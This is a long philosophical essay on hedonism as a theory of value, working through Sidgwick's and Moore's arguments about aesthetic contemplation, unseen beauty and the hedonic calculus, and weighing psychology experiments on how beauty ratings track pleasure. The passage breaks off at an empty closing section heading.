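# Non-hedonic goods and the case against hedonism: aesthetic contemplation, the cost of pleasure, and pleasure gained by wrongdoing

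## What hedonism claims and what would refute it

Hedonism names several philosophical views on which only pleasure and pain matter, whether to what is good, what people ought to do, or what moves them to act. The word comes from *hēdonē*, the Greek for pleasure. Heathwood (2013), in *Hedonism*, traces the idea to the Indian philosopher Cārvāka, around 600 BCE, and the Greek philosopher Aristippus. It was most popular in the 18th and 19th centuries, when the English reformers Jeremy Bentham and John Stuart Mill built a theory of law and morals on it. *Hedonism*, a chapter of G. E. Moore's *Principia Ethica* (1903), did much to end that popularity. Most philosophers since have thought the view false, though a few still defend it, including Bramble (2016) and Fanciullo (2020), in *Reviving Hedonism*.

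In everyday English, a hedonist is someone who chases sensual pleasure and gives little thought to the future. Philosophical hedonists have mostly been more moderate. They count the pleasures of friendship, mathematics and novels along with those of food and sex, and they often recommend the quieter ones, which last longer and have fewer unpleasant after-effects.

### Four views under one name

The debate centres on hedonism as a theory of value, which holds that pleasure is the only thing good in itself and pain the only thing bad in itself, so how good a world is depends only on how much of each it contains. Below, "hedonism" without a qualifier means this theory. Two of the classic objections target it directly. One is that contemplating beauty has value beyond the pleasure it gives. The other is that the pleasure someone takes in another person's suffering makes the world no better.

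A narrower view concerns well-being, meaning how well a life goes for the person living it. It holds that only pleasure makes a life better for that person. Heathwood separates the two views because a benefit to a person need not improve the world, as when he does not deserve it. A thought experiment by W. D. Ross, a 20th-century critic of hedonism, shows the difference. Ross imagined two universes with the same totals of pleasure, pain, virtue and vice. In one the virtuous are happy and the vicious miserable, and in the other the reverse is true. He thought very few people would hesitate to call the first much better. If he is right, the example is a serious problem for hedonism about value but not for hedonism about well-being, since the happy vicious people may still be doing well for themselves. The objection that some pleasures do a person more harm than good, by contrast, is about well-being.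 It becomes an objection about value in general when the harm falls on someone else.

Hedonism can also be a theory of right action. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hedonism* lists two main forms. Hedonistic egoists hold that each person ought to do whatever brings them the most pleasure, minus pain. Hedonistic utilitarians hold that the right act produces the greatest total of pleasure minus pain for everyone it affects, counting each person's pleasure equally. The standard objection to utilitarianism is that it would sometimes require harming an innocent person. Someone who accepts that objection could drop the rule of maximising and keep a hedonist theory of value, so the objection does not settle what is good.

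Finally, psychological hedonism claims that each person desires only his own pleasure for its own sake. In *Methods of Ethics*, Henry Sidgwick, himself a hedonist about value, denied that any ethical conclusion follows from this. If a law of nature forced me to pursue my own greatest pleasure, it would be empty to tell me that I ought to pursue it, since a rule of reason has to be one that I could break. The contrast between seeking pleasure among other things and living for it alone bears on psychological hedonism and on the practical advice that people draw from hedonism about value. It does less damage to hedonism about value itself because, as Heathwood points out, hedonists have long granted that some people enjoy their lives most when enjoyment is not their goal.

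### Intrinsic value and the hedonic total

A thing has intrinsic value if it is good for its own sake, apart from what it leads to. Medicine is good only because it brings health or relief, so its value is instrumental. If anything is good as a means, something else must be good as an end, and hedonists think the ultimate end is always pleasure. In *Value Theory*, Hurka distinguishes a strict sense of "intrinsic" from a looser one. In the strict sense, a thing's intrinsic value can depend only on what the thing is like in itself. In the looser sense, its intrinsic value is its own share of the world's goodness, whatever that share depends on. A pleasure that is good only if the person feeling it is virtuous could be intrinsically good only in the looser sense.

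To compare outcomes, a hedonist needs amounts. Bentham, in *An Introduction to the Principles of Morals and Legislation*, listed seven things that a legislator should consider: a pleasure's intensity, its duration, how certain it is, how soon it will come, how likely it is to bring more pleasures, how likely it is not to bring pains, and how many people it reaches. Most of these concern prediction, or the spread of pleasure across people. For one person and one pleasure, taken by itself, only intensity and duration remain. The hedonic total is then the sum of all pleasures minus the sum of all pains, each measured by intensity times duration:

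hedonic total = Σ (intensity × duration) of pleasures − Σ (intensity × duration) of pains

Suppose someone enjoys a two-hour walk at intensity 3 but has a headache at intensity 4 for half an hour of it. The pleasure is 3 × 2 = 6 and the pain is 4 × ½ = 2, so the net total is 4. Half an hour of pleasure at intensity 8, with no pain, also totals 8 × ½ = 4. For a hedonist of Bentham's kind, the two experiences are equally good.

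The sum assumes that pleasure and pain belong on one scale, and that a unit of pain is exactly as bad as a unit of pleasure is good. Hurka attributes that symmetry to both Bentham and Sidgwick, but a hedonist can reject it, and if pain counts double, the walk is worth only 2. The sum also assumes that intensities come in amounts at all. Sidgwick acknowledged that the method works only so far as we assume that degrees of desirability are "definitely given in experience". Bentham did not expect anyone to run the whole calculation before every moral judgment or vote, but thought of it as a standard to keep in view.

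### Three claims, and the cases that would refute them

Hedonism about value breaks up into three claims, and a critic can deny one of them without denying the others.

| Claim | Pair of cases that would refute it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Necessity: nothing is intrinsically good unless it is pleasure | Neither case contains any pleasure or pain, yet one is better | Two worlds that nobody ever sees, one beautiful and one a heap of filth |
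| Sufficiency: every pleasure is intrinsically good, whatever its source or object | One case contains an extra pleasure and is otherwise the same, yet is no better | A torturer who enjoys his victim's pain and a torturer who feels nothing |
| Proportion: intrinsic value rises exactly with the amount of pleasure | Both cases contain the same amount of pleasure, yet one is better | A drunkard delighted to be smashing crockery and a man absorbed in *King Lear* |

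The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hedonism* sets a weaker requirement for refuting the necessity claim, which is that two cases be equal in pleasure and pain but unequal in value. This requirement seems to me too weak when both cases contain pleasure. In the case of Ross's two universes, a defender could reply that pleasure is still the only good, but that a deserved pleasure is worth more than an undeserved one. The American philosopher Fred Feldman has developed a version of hedonism with that structure, and Mill similarly ranked the pleasures of the intellect above those of the body. Critics doubt that these theories are still hedonism. But someone who adopts one has given up the proportion claim and may keep the necessity claim, so Ross's pair refutes the proportion claim more surely than the necessity claim.

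The proportion claim is the easiest of the three to refute. Any pair in the table that refutes one of the other claims also refutes this one, because value in that pair is not proportional to the amount of pleasure. The proportion claim can also be false while the other two are true.

Such pairs are hard to judge because a critic has to keep everything else the same, including later effects, and people do not always manage this when they react to an example. Sidgwick thought that people shrink from calling certain pleasures good because experience has taught them that pain follows, and that they remain reluctant even when the example excludes the pain. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article warns of the opposite error. If people are offered two lives equal in pleasure, one of which has more knowledge or friendship, they will choose the richer one because they lose no pleasure by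 doing so. They may choose it just in case the extra thing has value, without having any view on whether it does. A preference for the man reading *Lear* is therefore some evidence against the proportion claim, but weaker evidence than it seems.

### What pleasure is

All of these pairs depend on judging whether two amounts of pleasure are equal, and philosophers disagree about what is being compared.

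On the felt-quality account, pleasure is a feeling, or an aspect of how experiences feel, that all pleasant experiences share. Sidgwick looked for this shared feeling across the whole range of pleasures, from coarse bodily ones to refined intellectual ones, but found nothing common to them except that the person who has them apprehends them as desirable. Feldman, in *Utilitarianism, hedonism, and desert*, says that "there simply is no such feeling." He gives the example of a man on a beach who enjoys the smell of the salt air and the warmth of the sun on his skin, two sensations that feel nothing like each other.

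Hurka's comparison of pleasantness to loudness gives defenders of the felt quality a decent answer. We never hear loudness by itself, but we can rank sounds by loudness even when they differ completely in pitch and timbre. Likewise, we might never feel pleasantness by itself but still be able to pick it out. In *Because it feels good*, Moen (2012) treats pleasure and pain as the two ends of one dimension along which all experiences vary. On this view, the man on the beach has two different sensations that share the quality of pleasantness.

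On the attitudinal account, an experience is a pleasure because the person having it likes it, is pleased to be having it, or wants it while having it. Heathwood supports this with the case of a creature that has the supposed special feeling of pleasure but isn't at all attracted to it, and has the feeling of pain but isn't at all bothered by it. It sounds wrong to say that this creature is enjoying itself or suffering. Another case is awkward for the account. Someone lives for months with a whining refrigerator, stops noticing the noise, and feels sudden relief when it stops. If the noise was unpleasant all along, as Bramble thinks, then an experience can be unpleasant even if the person having it has no attitude to it. Feldman denies that anyone can have an experience without being aware of it.

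The accounts define "intensity" differently. If pleasure is a felt quality, its intensity is the strength of that quality, as volume is the strength of a sound. If pleasure is an attitude, its intensity is how much the person likes the experience or wants it to go on. Suppose a woman listening to a slow string quartet feels calm and nothing in her experience is vivid, but she would not swap the half hour for anything else on offer. Her pleasure may be mild by the felt-quality measure and yet among her greatest by the attitudinal one. A critic might object that her experience is better than a livelier one without being more intensely pleasant. This objection is harder to make against the attitudinal hedonist, who can answer that her strong liking is the intensity.

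One problem with that answer is that strength of wanting is sometimes a poor guide to pleasure. Sidgwick noted that being tickled gives us a strong urge to make it stop, although it is hardly painful. Another problem is that the more closely pleasure is tied to whatever people want, the closer hedonism comes to a rival theory, on which the good is getting what one desires. Sidgwick's own definition raises a related difficulty. If pleasure is feeling that we apprehend as desirable, then, as he admitted, calling pleasure the ultimate good has "chiefly a negative significance". It amounts to saying that nothing except desirable feeling is ultimately desirable, and the remaining dispute is over whether anything else is.

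### Why anyone is a hedonist

The case for hedonism begins with the claim that pleasure is good and pain is bad, which almost nobody disputes. Someone in agony needs no theory to know that it is bad, and innocent enjoyment seems good without further explanation. Critics of hedonism accept this much. Moore wrote of the doctrine that pleasure is one good among others, "I shall not dispute its truth", and Hurka thinks hedonism is on strong ground up to this point. Even critics who hold that a torturer's pleasure is worthless do not say the same of pleasure in general. The critics object to the further claims that only pleasure is good, that every pleasure is good, and that more pleasure is always better.

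The British philosopher Roger Crisp argues from this agreement that the case for rival goods is weaker. Few serious thinkers have denied that innocent pleasure is good, while philosophers have long disputed the value of friendship, knowledge and other proposed goods. I think this supports at most modest confidence in hedonism, because agreement that pleasure is good is not direct evidence about whether other things are. The Stanford Encyclopedia's entry also raises a doubt about whose opinions are being counted. Western philosophy has been individualistic and its authors mostly men, in societies that left the care of relationships largely to women. This may partly explain its reluctance to accept that relationships are good in themselves.

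An older argument for hedonism relies on psychological hedonism. Mill reasoned that the only proof that a thing is visible is that people see it, so the only evidence that a thing is desirable is that people desire it. He thought that people ultimately desire only happiness, by which he meant pleasure and the absence of pain. Moore replied that the analogy fails because "desirable" means deserving to be desired, and people can desire bad things. The psychology also looks wrong. People want their children to be happy, or want to play a piano part just right, and the pleasure they feel when they succeed does not show that they wanted these things as a means to pleasure. Heathwood adds that even if the psychology is right, the argument supports the desire theory instead of hedonism. If pleasure is good because people desire it, then being desired is the basic fact about value.

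Simplicity is a better reason to accept hedonism. Hedonists need only one good and one evil, and they say that knowledge, freedom, virtue and beauty seemed good to us because they all tend to produce pleasure. Moen challenges pluralists, who believe in several basic goods, to explain why those goods all tend to produce pleasure if pleasure is not what makes them valuable. Sidgwick had noticed the same pattern, and thought that common sense praises these things roughly in proportion to the happiness they produce. He observed that people admire science most when it produces useful results, and that when they seriously dispute a branch of it, as they did over vivisection, both sides argue about benefits and suffering.

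Sidgwick's strongest argument, I think, is that we need a common standard for choosing between truth, beauty and the relief of pain, and that pleasure supplies one. He reported that he could neither find nor construct another systematic standard that deserved serious consideration. Pluralists do need to explain how to make such choices, but needing a common measure does not guarantee that one exists, and Hurka objects to achieving unity by ignoring values that seem compelling. Another possible explanation for the clustering is that we enjoy friendship and understanding partly because we see that they are good.

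Hedonism probably remains appealing because it is hard to see what else could matter if nobody enjoyed it. Heathwood asks us to picture a person who has friends, knowledge and fine paintings but is utterly unimpressed by all of it. It is hard to believe that these things are doing him any good. The underlying thought is that whatever benefits a person must engage him somehow. This fits the attitudinal account of pleasure much better than the felt-quality account, on which pleasure is one more feeling that he might be indifferent to. It also supports hedonism only about well-being, not about what makes a universe good, because, as Heathwood notes, nothing could engage a universe.

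Even for well-being, the example does not establish hedonism, because enjoyment could be necessary for every good life while part of the good lies in what the person enjoys. Some philosophers hold that the good consists in enjoying activities and relationships that merit enjoyment. They can agree that a painting does not benefit a man who is bored by it, but still deny that its benefit to a man who loves it depends only on how much pleasure he gets.

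## Aesthetic contemplation and the intensity of pleasure

A string quartet rarely gives anyone as strong a pleasure as a hot bath on a cold day, or a meal after a long fast. Many people would still call the music the better experience. Aesthetic contemplation means attentive awareness of something for its beauty or artistic merit, and critics of hedonism have long used it against the claim that value rises exactly with the amount of pleasure. Their argument has two premises and a conclusion:

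1. Some experiences of beauty are less intensely pleasant than some bodily pleasures of the same length.
2. Some of those experiences of beauty are nonetheless better in themselves.
3. So the intrinsic value of an experience does not rise exactly with the amount of pleasure in it.

Suppose a woman has a free hour. She can listen to music, which she will enjoy at an average intensity of 4, or lie in a hot bath, which she will enjoy at 6. Neither involves any pain or affects anyone else. Suppose also that the later effects are equal, so that she will be just as rested after either, will remember both with the same fondness, and will not learn anything from the music that helps her enjoy other music. Multiplying intensity by hours gives a hedonic total of 4 for the music and 6 for the bath, so a hedonist of Bentham's kind has to call the bath better. The same hedonist has to rank even a 41-minute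 bath above the hour of music, since 6 × 41/60 = 4.1.

The critic could simplify the case by setting both pleasures at 4, so that it no longer matters whether beauty is less pleasant than a bath. But a preference between equal pleasures is weak evidence, because the person gives up no pleasure by choosing the music. When the bath is at 6, choosing the music means giving up two units of pleasure, so the preference is better evidence. But the critic then has to show that the music really is less pleasant, which is partly a question for psychologists.

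Even if the argument succeeds, it does not show that anything without pleasure is good, because the music is pleasant. It also does not rule out Mill's view that some kinds of pleasure are worth more than others. A hedonist who wants to keep the proportion claim must say either that the music is at least as pleasant as the bath or, as Sidgwick did, that it only seems better.

### Sidgwick's defence

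Sidgwick accepted that people sometimes judge the contemplation of beauty preferable to a more pleasant state, but he denied that they are then comparing two states of consciousness. In his view, either they have in mind effects on their later consciousness, or they care about something outside consciousness, which he called an objective relation between the mind and something else. The example of the music and the bath excludes later effects, so Sidgwick would have to explain the preference by the objective relation.

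Sidgwick's clearest example is a man who may prefer knowing the truth to half-believing comfortable fictions, even if the truth is more painful and he expects no later benefit from it. If he then learns that what he took for the truth was false, he will feel that he chose wrongly, although his past experience has not changed. Sidgwick argued that no later discovery could have made the choice unreasonable if it had been only between two passing states of consciousness. The man wanted his beliefs to match the facts. Similarly, a man who prefers poverty and freedom to luxurious servitude would think he had chosen wrongly if he became convinced that nobody is free. And someone who gives up pleasure for beauty believes, on Sidgwick's account, that her idea of beauty matches a standard that is to some extent valid for all minds.

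This explanation works better for truth than for music. Nobody can know something false, so the man who discovers his error never had what he wanted. A listener who learns that critics despise her favourite quartet may be embarrassed, but she may still think an hour listening to it was better spent than an hour in the bath. Sidgwick could reply that she must then think the critics are wrong. Some listeners do, but others have no opinion about what is valid for all minds and prefer the music anyway.

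Even if Sidgwick is right about what people prefer, he has not yet defended hedonism, because if they value a relation to truth or beauty, they value something other than pleasure. He saw this. He allowed that someone might define "conscious life" broadly enough to include such relations and then count the contemplation of beauty as a good alongside happiness. He had two arguments against this view.

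One was an appeal to calm reflection, in what the 18th-century moralist Joseph Butler called "a cool hour". Sidgwick asked his readers to separate the relation to beauty or truth from the consciousness that accompanies and results from it. Taken alone, he thought, the relation is no more desirable in itself than a material object that has nothing to do with any conscious being. He also thought that the bare act of perceiving or knowing, without any feeling and without its relation to the thing known, is neutral. If the woman sets aside both whether the quartet is truly beautiful and the bare act of hearing the notes, only her pleasure is left, at intensity 4, and the bath offers 6.

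His other argument was that what people praise roughly matches what produces pleasure, which he thought obvious for beauty. He admitted that this could not be conclusive, since several cultivated people treat art and knowledge as ends apart from pleasure. He thought most people dislike the idea that pleasure is the only good partly because the word "pleasure" suggests the coarser and more common kinds, even to people who are trying to use it for every desirable feeling. People also tend to hear the doctrine as advice to pursue their own happiness at the expense of others. They are right to dislike that advice, but it is egoism, which a hedonist about value need not accept.

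These are good reasons to be wary of a quick verdict on the music and the bath. A reader who thinks of the bath as "mere pleasure" and the music as "something more" may be reacting to the words. But Sidgwick's explanations do not apply to someone who thinks of both as pleasures, is not worried about selfishness, and still judges the music better.

### Moore's reply

Moore's main objection was that even if contemplating a beautiful thing without enjoying it has no value, the value of enjoying it need not come entirely from the pleasure. Suppose that enjoying beauty is worth 10 and contemplating it without pleasure is worth 0. Sidgwick would conclude that the pleasure accounts for all 10. But the pleasure by itself might be worth only 1, or nothing, and most of the value might belong to the combination. Moore called such a combination an organic whole, meaning that its value differs from the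 sum of the values its parts have alone. To find out what the pleasure contributes, one would have to consider it by itself too, and Moore complained that Sidgwick had done this only with the contemplation.

Moore did so with the isolation test, asking what value a thing would have if it existed entirely alone. He began with pleasure that nobody is aware of, and quoted a conversation from Plato's *Philebus*. Socrates asks Protarchus whether he would accept a whole life of the greatest pleasures, and Protarchus says that he would need nothing else. Socrates points out that without intelligence, memory or true opinion he could not know that he was pleased, remember having been pleased or expect to be pleased later, and so would be living the life of an oyster. Protarchus has no answer. Moore concluded that pleasure is worth comparatively little without consciousness of it, so consciousness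 must be part of the end and not just a means to it. He admitted that this does hedonists little harm, since most of them had meant consciousness of pleasure all along.

Moore then applied the test to consciousness of pleasure alone. A mind in this state would be aware of pleasure and nothing else, not even of being aware. It would hear no music, feel no warm water and have no thoughts. Moore thought nobody could suppose this state very desirable, however much of it there was. Yet people do regard it as very desirable to enjoy particular things. He wrote that a pleasurable contemplation of beauty has an "immeasurably greater value" than consciousness of pleasure alone. If he is right, the pleasure cannot be all that makes the contemplation good.

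Moore also answered the argument from ordinary praise. He doubted that people's praise closely follows the production of pleasure, but said that even a close match would show only that pleasure is a reliable sign of what is good. Perhaps, as things are, the most pleasure usually accompanies the most of the other goods. He granted that this would be a strange coincidence, and said that we might have to accept it without an explanation. His reply is weak here, because hedonists can explain the match.

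Moore's reading of Sidgwick's examples is more damaging. Sidgwick had said that nobody would go on valuing freedom, or any form of social order, if they were certain it had no tendency to promote happiness. Moore pointed out that such examples show only that people do not call a thing good unless it yields some balance of pleasure, not that they think it better the more pleasure it yields. Someone could agree with Sidgwick about every example and still rank the music at 4 above the bath at 6.

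Moore also distinguished between being pleasant and leading to pleasure. Digging a drain is not much fun, but it may lead to a great deal of pleasure by saving a village from disease. Sidgwick claimed that people praise things in proportion to the pleasure they lead to. He did not claim that people rank experiences by how pleasant they are at the time. That second claim is the one relevant to intrinsic value, but Moore thought it would be plainly false, because people often rank a less pleasant experience above a more pleasant one. Sidgwick could reply that people are confusing means with ends, and prefer music to baths because music does them more good later. Moore answered that Sidgwick should then admit that he was contradicting common opinion about what is good as an end, instead of claiming its support.

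To show how sharp the conflict is, Moore imagined a heaven where the greatest possible pleasure came from endless indulgence in what he called bestiality, without any contemplation of beauty or personal affection. He also supposed that refined pleasures in this life were the best means of getting there. A hedonist would then have to say that all human effort should go towards reaching this heaven, and recommend art and friendship as the way to a state that contained neither. Moore called this view as false as it was paradoxical.

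Moore's example is a little unfair because bestiality disgusts people, and Sidgwick had already warned that moral and aesthetic instincts make us reluctant to call some pleasures good. A fairer heaven would be an endless hot bath that nobody ever tired of. That sounds much less horrible, though it is still hard to believe that it would be the best possible future. Moore also removed both beauty and affection. Someone might reject his heaven mainly because nobody in it loves anybody, so the example is better evidence against the proportion claim than for the value of beauty in particular.

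### A beautiful world that nobody sees

The music, the bath and the low heaven all contain pleasure. Moore also tried to show that beauty has some value when there is no pleasure, and even when nobody is aware of the beauty.

Sidgwick argued that, on reflection, nothing seems good except in relation to human existence, or at least to some consciousness. He wrote that no one would think it rational to aim at producing beauty in nature that no human being could ever contemplate. He thought that when people call beauty objective, they usually mean that one standard of beauty holds for all minds, not that beauty exists without relation to any mind.

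Moore replied that he did consider this rational. He asked his readers to imagine the most beautiful world they could, with mountains, rivers, sunsets and stars in perfect proportion, and then the ugliest, a single heap of filth. No human being has ever lived in either world or ever could. Moore asked whether it is still better that the beautiful world should exist, and whether someone who could produce one of the two should choose that one.

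If the answer is yes, the necessity claim is false. (Moore excluded only human observers, but a hedonist who counts the pleasures of animals would want to exclude those as well.) Moore called the case extreme and granted that in any real choice, effects on conscious beings would matter more than the mere existence of beauty. He also granted that the beautiful world would be better still with people in it to enjoy it. His argument requires only that, with nothing else at stake, there would be some reason to prefer beauty to filth.

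Nobody can consider Moore's case without picturing the two worlds. Readers enjoy picturing the beautiful one and recoil from the ugly one, and Moore meant to exclude those responses. They may think they are judging unseen beauty when they are only choosing which picture they would rather look at. The choice also harms nobody as the case stands. Suppose instead that replacing the heap of filth with the mountains would give one child a headache for an afternoon. Someone who thinks that the beauty of a whole world has real value, seen or unseen, should at least hesitate before sparing the child. Many people would not hesitate, which suggests that they put the value of unseen beauty close to zero.

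Moore himself moved in this direction. Later in *Principia Ethica* he described the value of unseen beauty as negligible compared with the value of being conscious of beauty. By *Ethics* (1912), he thought that nothing could be intrinsically good unless it contained both some feeling and some other form of consciousness, and that the feeling might always have to include some pleasure. This abandons his argument from the unseen beautiful world, but it does not concede the necessity claim, because a good that must contain pleasure may still owe part of its value to something else in it. Moore also kept his objection to the proportion claim. He argued in *Ethics* that hedonists have to prefer a world containing only pleasure to a world that also has knowledge, love and the enjoyment of beauty, so long as the first contains slightly more pleasure.

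### Can anyone judge pleasure by itself?

That argument again depends on imagining pleasure with nothing else, and whether this is possible depends on what pleasure is. On an attitudinal account, being pleased always means being pleased about something, so a mind conscious only of pleasure would be as impossible as a belief that is not about anything. An attitudinal hedonist can therefore decline to answer Moore's question, because we learn nothing about the value of people's actual pleasures by failing to see value in something impossible.

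The answer is less definite on felt-quality accounts. If pleasantness is like loudness, as Hurka suggests, it cannot occur by itself. A view that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy attributes to Lin suits Moore better. It holds that a sensory pleasure, such as the enjoyment of salt air, consists of a sensation and a pleasantness that is the same in every sensory pleasure. One could then consider the pleasantness separately, even if it never occurred separately. Moore thought this was enough, because he wanted to know which part we value, and it did not matter to him whether we could ever get one without the other. That is reasonable when two things merely go together. Someone can ask whether she values a fire for its warmth or its light, even if every fire gives both. Moore's approach is less reasonable if pleasantness is only a feature of other experiences, because then there is no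 separate thing whose value we could estimate.

Some pleasures come close to being isolated. Someone half asleep in a warm bath feels the warmth and thinks of nothing. Most people would say that this is at least mildly good, and Moore did not need to deny it. He asked whether such a state would be very good in any quantity, and our judgments about that are not very reliable. We imagine the state from outside and bring along our own need for variety, so we feel a boredom that the bather would not feel. Protarchus also seems to be thinking of what he would lose by becoming an oyster. A person can dread losing their memory and intelligence without judging that the oyster's contentment has no value.

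Comparing totals avoids having to imagine pure pleasure. Suppose an oyster-like creature feels a faint pleasure in warm water, at intensity 1, for a million hours, or about 114 years without a break. Its hedonic total is 1,000,000. A person who lives for 80 years, is awake for 16 hours a day and has an average intensity of 2 after subtracting pains has a total of 2 × 16 × 365 × 80 = 934,400. A hedonist like Bentham must say that the creature's life contains more good than the person's. Almost everyone finds this incredible, and doubling the creature's lifespan does not make it more convincing. The critic will say that no amount of faint pleasure can make up for what the creature lacks, to which the hedonist will reply that a million hours and two million hours feel the same when we imagine them, so our reaction shows only that we are bad at adding up small amounts.

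Sidgwick and Moore both appealed to the sober judgment of reflective people, but Moore, who had studied Sidgwick's argument closely, reached the opposite conclusion. When two careful philosophers disagree after reflection, we shouldn't have much confidence in either conclusion. The comparison between the music and the bath is easier to judge because people have both experiences, but it is useful only if the music is less pleasant than the bath.

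### Measuring beauty and pleasure

The psychologists Aenne Brielmann and Denis Pelli have run several experiments on how closely the feeling of beauty follows pleasure. One, published in 2017 as *Beauty Requires Thought*, had 62 participants. According to Daily Nous' *Psychologists Test Kant’s Aesthetics*, they said how much pleasure and beauty they felt while looking at an image, tasting a candy or touching a soft teddy bear. Some of the images were beautiful, some merely nice, and some neutral, like a chair in a furniture catalogue. In some trials the participants also did a distracting memory task. The summary in Neuroscience News reports that the strength of pleasure rose linearly with the feeling of beauty. Distraction greatly reduced both feelings when the object normally gave strong pleasure, but made little difference when it was less pleasant. Strong pleasure always felt beautiful,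 even when it came from something like candy.

Brielmann and Pelli concluded that beauty requires thought. Luoto (2017), in *Commentary: Beauty Requires Thought*, objected that in one experiment 55% of participants, while distracted, still rated an image they had chosen themselves as definitely beautiful. Thought seems to strengthen the feeling of beauty but is not always necessary for it.

The candy trials are more awkward for the critic of hedonism. *Commentary: Commentary: Beauty Requires Thought*, a reply to Luoto, reports that 37% of participants answered "definitely yes" when asked about the beauty of candy. If these participants found candy beautiful, then contemplating beauty and enjoying a bodily pleasure may not be clearly different kinds of experience. Perhaps they were only using "beautiful" to mean "lovely". *Brain's geometries for movements and beauty judgments* draws the opposite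 conclusion from ordinary usage. It accepts that intense beauty requires intense pleasure but denies that pleasure is enough, because people call smells and tastes good rather than beautiful.

Hedonists care about duration as well as intensity. In *Beauty at a glance*, Brielmann, Vale and Pelli (2017) gave 21 people a candy or showed them an image, which either they had picked as "movingly beautiful" or others had already rated. Each trial lasted between 1 and 30 seconds. The participants rated their pleasure continuously during the trial and for a minute afterwards, then said whether they had felt beauty. Neither the strength of the pleasure nor the feeling of beauty depended on how long the trial lasted. A longer look at an equally pleasant image gives more pleasure in total, so the feeling of beauty appears to follow the intensity of pleasure rather than the total amount. The trials were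 too short, however, to test some of what people value in music, which can depend on hearing a theme return after ten minutes.

In the largest of these experiments, reported in *Intense Beauty Requires Intense Pleasure* (Brielmann and Pelli, 2019), 757 people in the United States rated how intensely they felt beauty from photographs of animals, objects, people and scenes. Each participant rated 225 of the 900 photographs on a scale from 1 to 7. The pleasure ratings came from an earlier study of a different but similar group, who used a 7-point scale from unpleasant to pleasant. The average beauty and pleasure ratings had a correlation of 0.75, and pleasure accounted for about 57% of the variation in beauty between photographs. Photographs with an average pleasure rating of 4 or less seldom had an average beauty rating above 5, the median.

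Afterwards the participants filled in a questionnaire about their general ability to feel pleasure. None of those with the lowest scores had an average beauty rating above 5, while half of the others did. Severe depression did not have this effect. This suggests that people need to be able to feel pleasure to feel intense beauty, though the link was modest across the whole group, with a correlation of about 0.3 for the pictures most people found beautiful.

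These results count against imagining the music and the bath as a case where the listener has an intense experience of beauty but hardly enjoys it. They leave open whether some beautiful experiences are less pleasant than a bath. Two photographs in the set had almost the same average beauty rating, 5.66 for a tornado and 5.67 for fireworks, but the fireworks had an average pleasure rating of 5.95 and the tornado 2.70, which is in the unpleasant half of the scale. Brielmann and Pelli themselves say that unpleasant images can be beautiful, so the word "requires" in their title is too strong.

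The tornado falls short of a counterexample, however, because different people gave the two ratings. Those who found it beautiful might also have found it thrilling, while others found it frightening. This is a real possibility because people disagree a good deal about beauty. Brielmann and Pelli estimated that shared taste explained 19% of the variation in individual beauty ratings and personal taste 58%. To find a counterexample, researchers would need the same person to rate both how beautiful a picture is and how much pleasure it gives while looking at it.

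In *Beauty, the feeling*, Brielmann, Nuzzo and Pelli (2021) collected ratings of both beauty and pleasure from the same people. They ran ten experiments with 851 participants in the United States, Britain and India. Some participants rated images and popular songs, and others recalled an intense experience of beauty from their own lives. The researchers then estimated how much the beauty rating changed with each other rating, with the rest held constant. In one analysis, an extra point of pleasure was associated with 0.28 more points of beauty for images, but only 0.07 more for music. For music, an extra point of meaningfulness was associated with 0.21 more points of beauty. Across images and music together, an extra point of feeling moved was associated with 0.18 more.

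On these figures, a song rated three points more pleasant than another, and otherwise rated the same, is only about 0.2 points more beautiful, while a song rated three points more meaningful is about 0.6 points more beautiful. This would support the critic's view that the worth of music does not lie mainly in its pleasantness. But in their other analysis, which used a different list of questions, Brielmann and colleagues found no such difference between music and images, and an extra point of pleasure went with 0.21 points of beauty for both. The songs were also the opening bars of five all-time chart hits, which are very different from late Beethoven.

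The relation between beauty and pleasure also varies between people. In each of two cluster analyses, about a third of the participants gave beauty ratings that correlated only weakly with their other ratings, including pleasure. When people recalled their most beautiful experiences, they seldom mentioned art and more often described something active and social, such as a family holiday. The solitary listener in the philosophers' example may not be typical of how people encounter beauty, but the argument needs only that some experiences are like hers.

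Sad music looks like a better case for the critic than cheerful songs, because it seems to add pain. Brielmann and Pelli cite earlier research finding that people like sad music and often listen to it when they are already sad, which psychologists call the sad music paradox. Suppose someone listens to a lament for an hour with pleasure at intensity 5 and sadness that hurts at intensity 3, so the hedonic total is 5 − 3 = 2. If she judges that hour better than an hour of cheerful songs with pleasure at intensity 4, and not because she will feel better afterwards, her judgment conflicts with the proportion claim.

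A hedonist will question the 3 assigned to sadness. Sadness at a lament is not grief over a death. Perhaps it does not hurt at all, or perhaps the listener enjoys it. In that case the total is 5, and the lament ranks higher on pleasure alone. The finding that people like sad music fits both descriptions, because people can say they like a piece when they enjoy it or when they find it painful but worth hearing. The same goes for disturbing art. Someone badly shaken by a performance of *King Lear* may say that it was not pleasant but that she is very glad she stayed. We would learn more from separate measures of her pleasure, her distress and how worthwhile she found the evening than from a single rating of liking.

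### What a correlation leaves open

If better experiments found a perfect correlation between beauty and pleasure, hedonists could explain it by saying that beautiful things are good only because they cause pleasure. But someone who thinks that awareness of beauty is good in itself would also expect the correlation, if people take pleasure in beauty because they recognise its worth. So would someone who thinks that the value belongs to the pleasure and the contemplation together. Brielmann and Pelli raise the possibility that people make both judgments from a single feeling and just require more of it before they use the word "beautiful". All four accounts predict the same ratings. Moore made much the same point about Sidgwick's "rough proportion".

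The researchers asked people how much beauty and how much pleasure they felt, not which experiences were better. Drawing a conclusion about value from those ratings requires a further premise about which of the two matters, and hedonists and their critics disagree about that premise. A thing's value can also depend on what would be true if it occurred without what usually accompanies it. A perfect correlation between beauty and pleasure would mean only that nobody in the sample had experienced one without the other.

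The experiments can still change how much we trust our judgments. If intense beauty nearly always comes with intense pleasure, a person who calls the music better may be responding to pleasure that she has not noticed or has rated too low. The pleasure of listening is more diffuse than the pleasure of a bath or a meal, which is easy to locate in the body. The hedonist can say that the music gave her more pleasure than 4, perhaps 7, so her preference may be right for hedonist reasons.

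Whether that reply works depends on how the hedonist arrives at the 7. If evidence other than the preference supports it, such as continuous pleasure ratings that are higher for the music than for the bath, the critic has chosen a bad example and needs another. But if the only evidence is that she prefers the music, the hedonist has assumed that people always prefer the greater pleasure. No experience could then count as better but less pleasant, whatever anyone felt, and the proportion claim would be safe only because the hedonist had defined the amount of pleasure to fit it.

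## Where the extra value of aesthetic experience could come from

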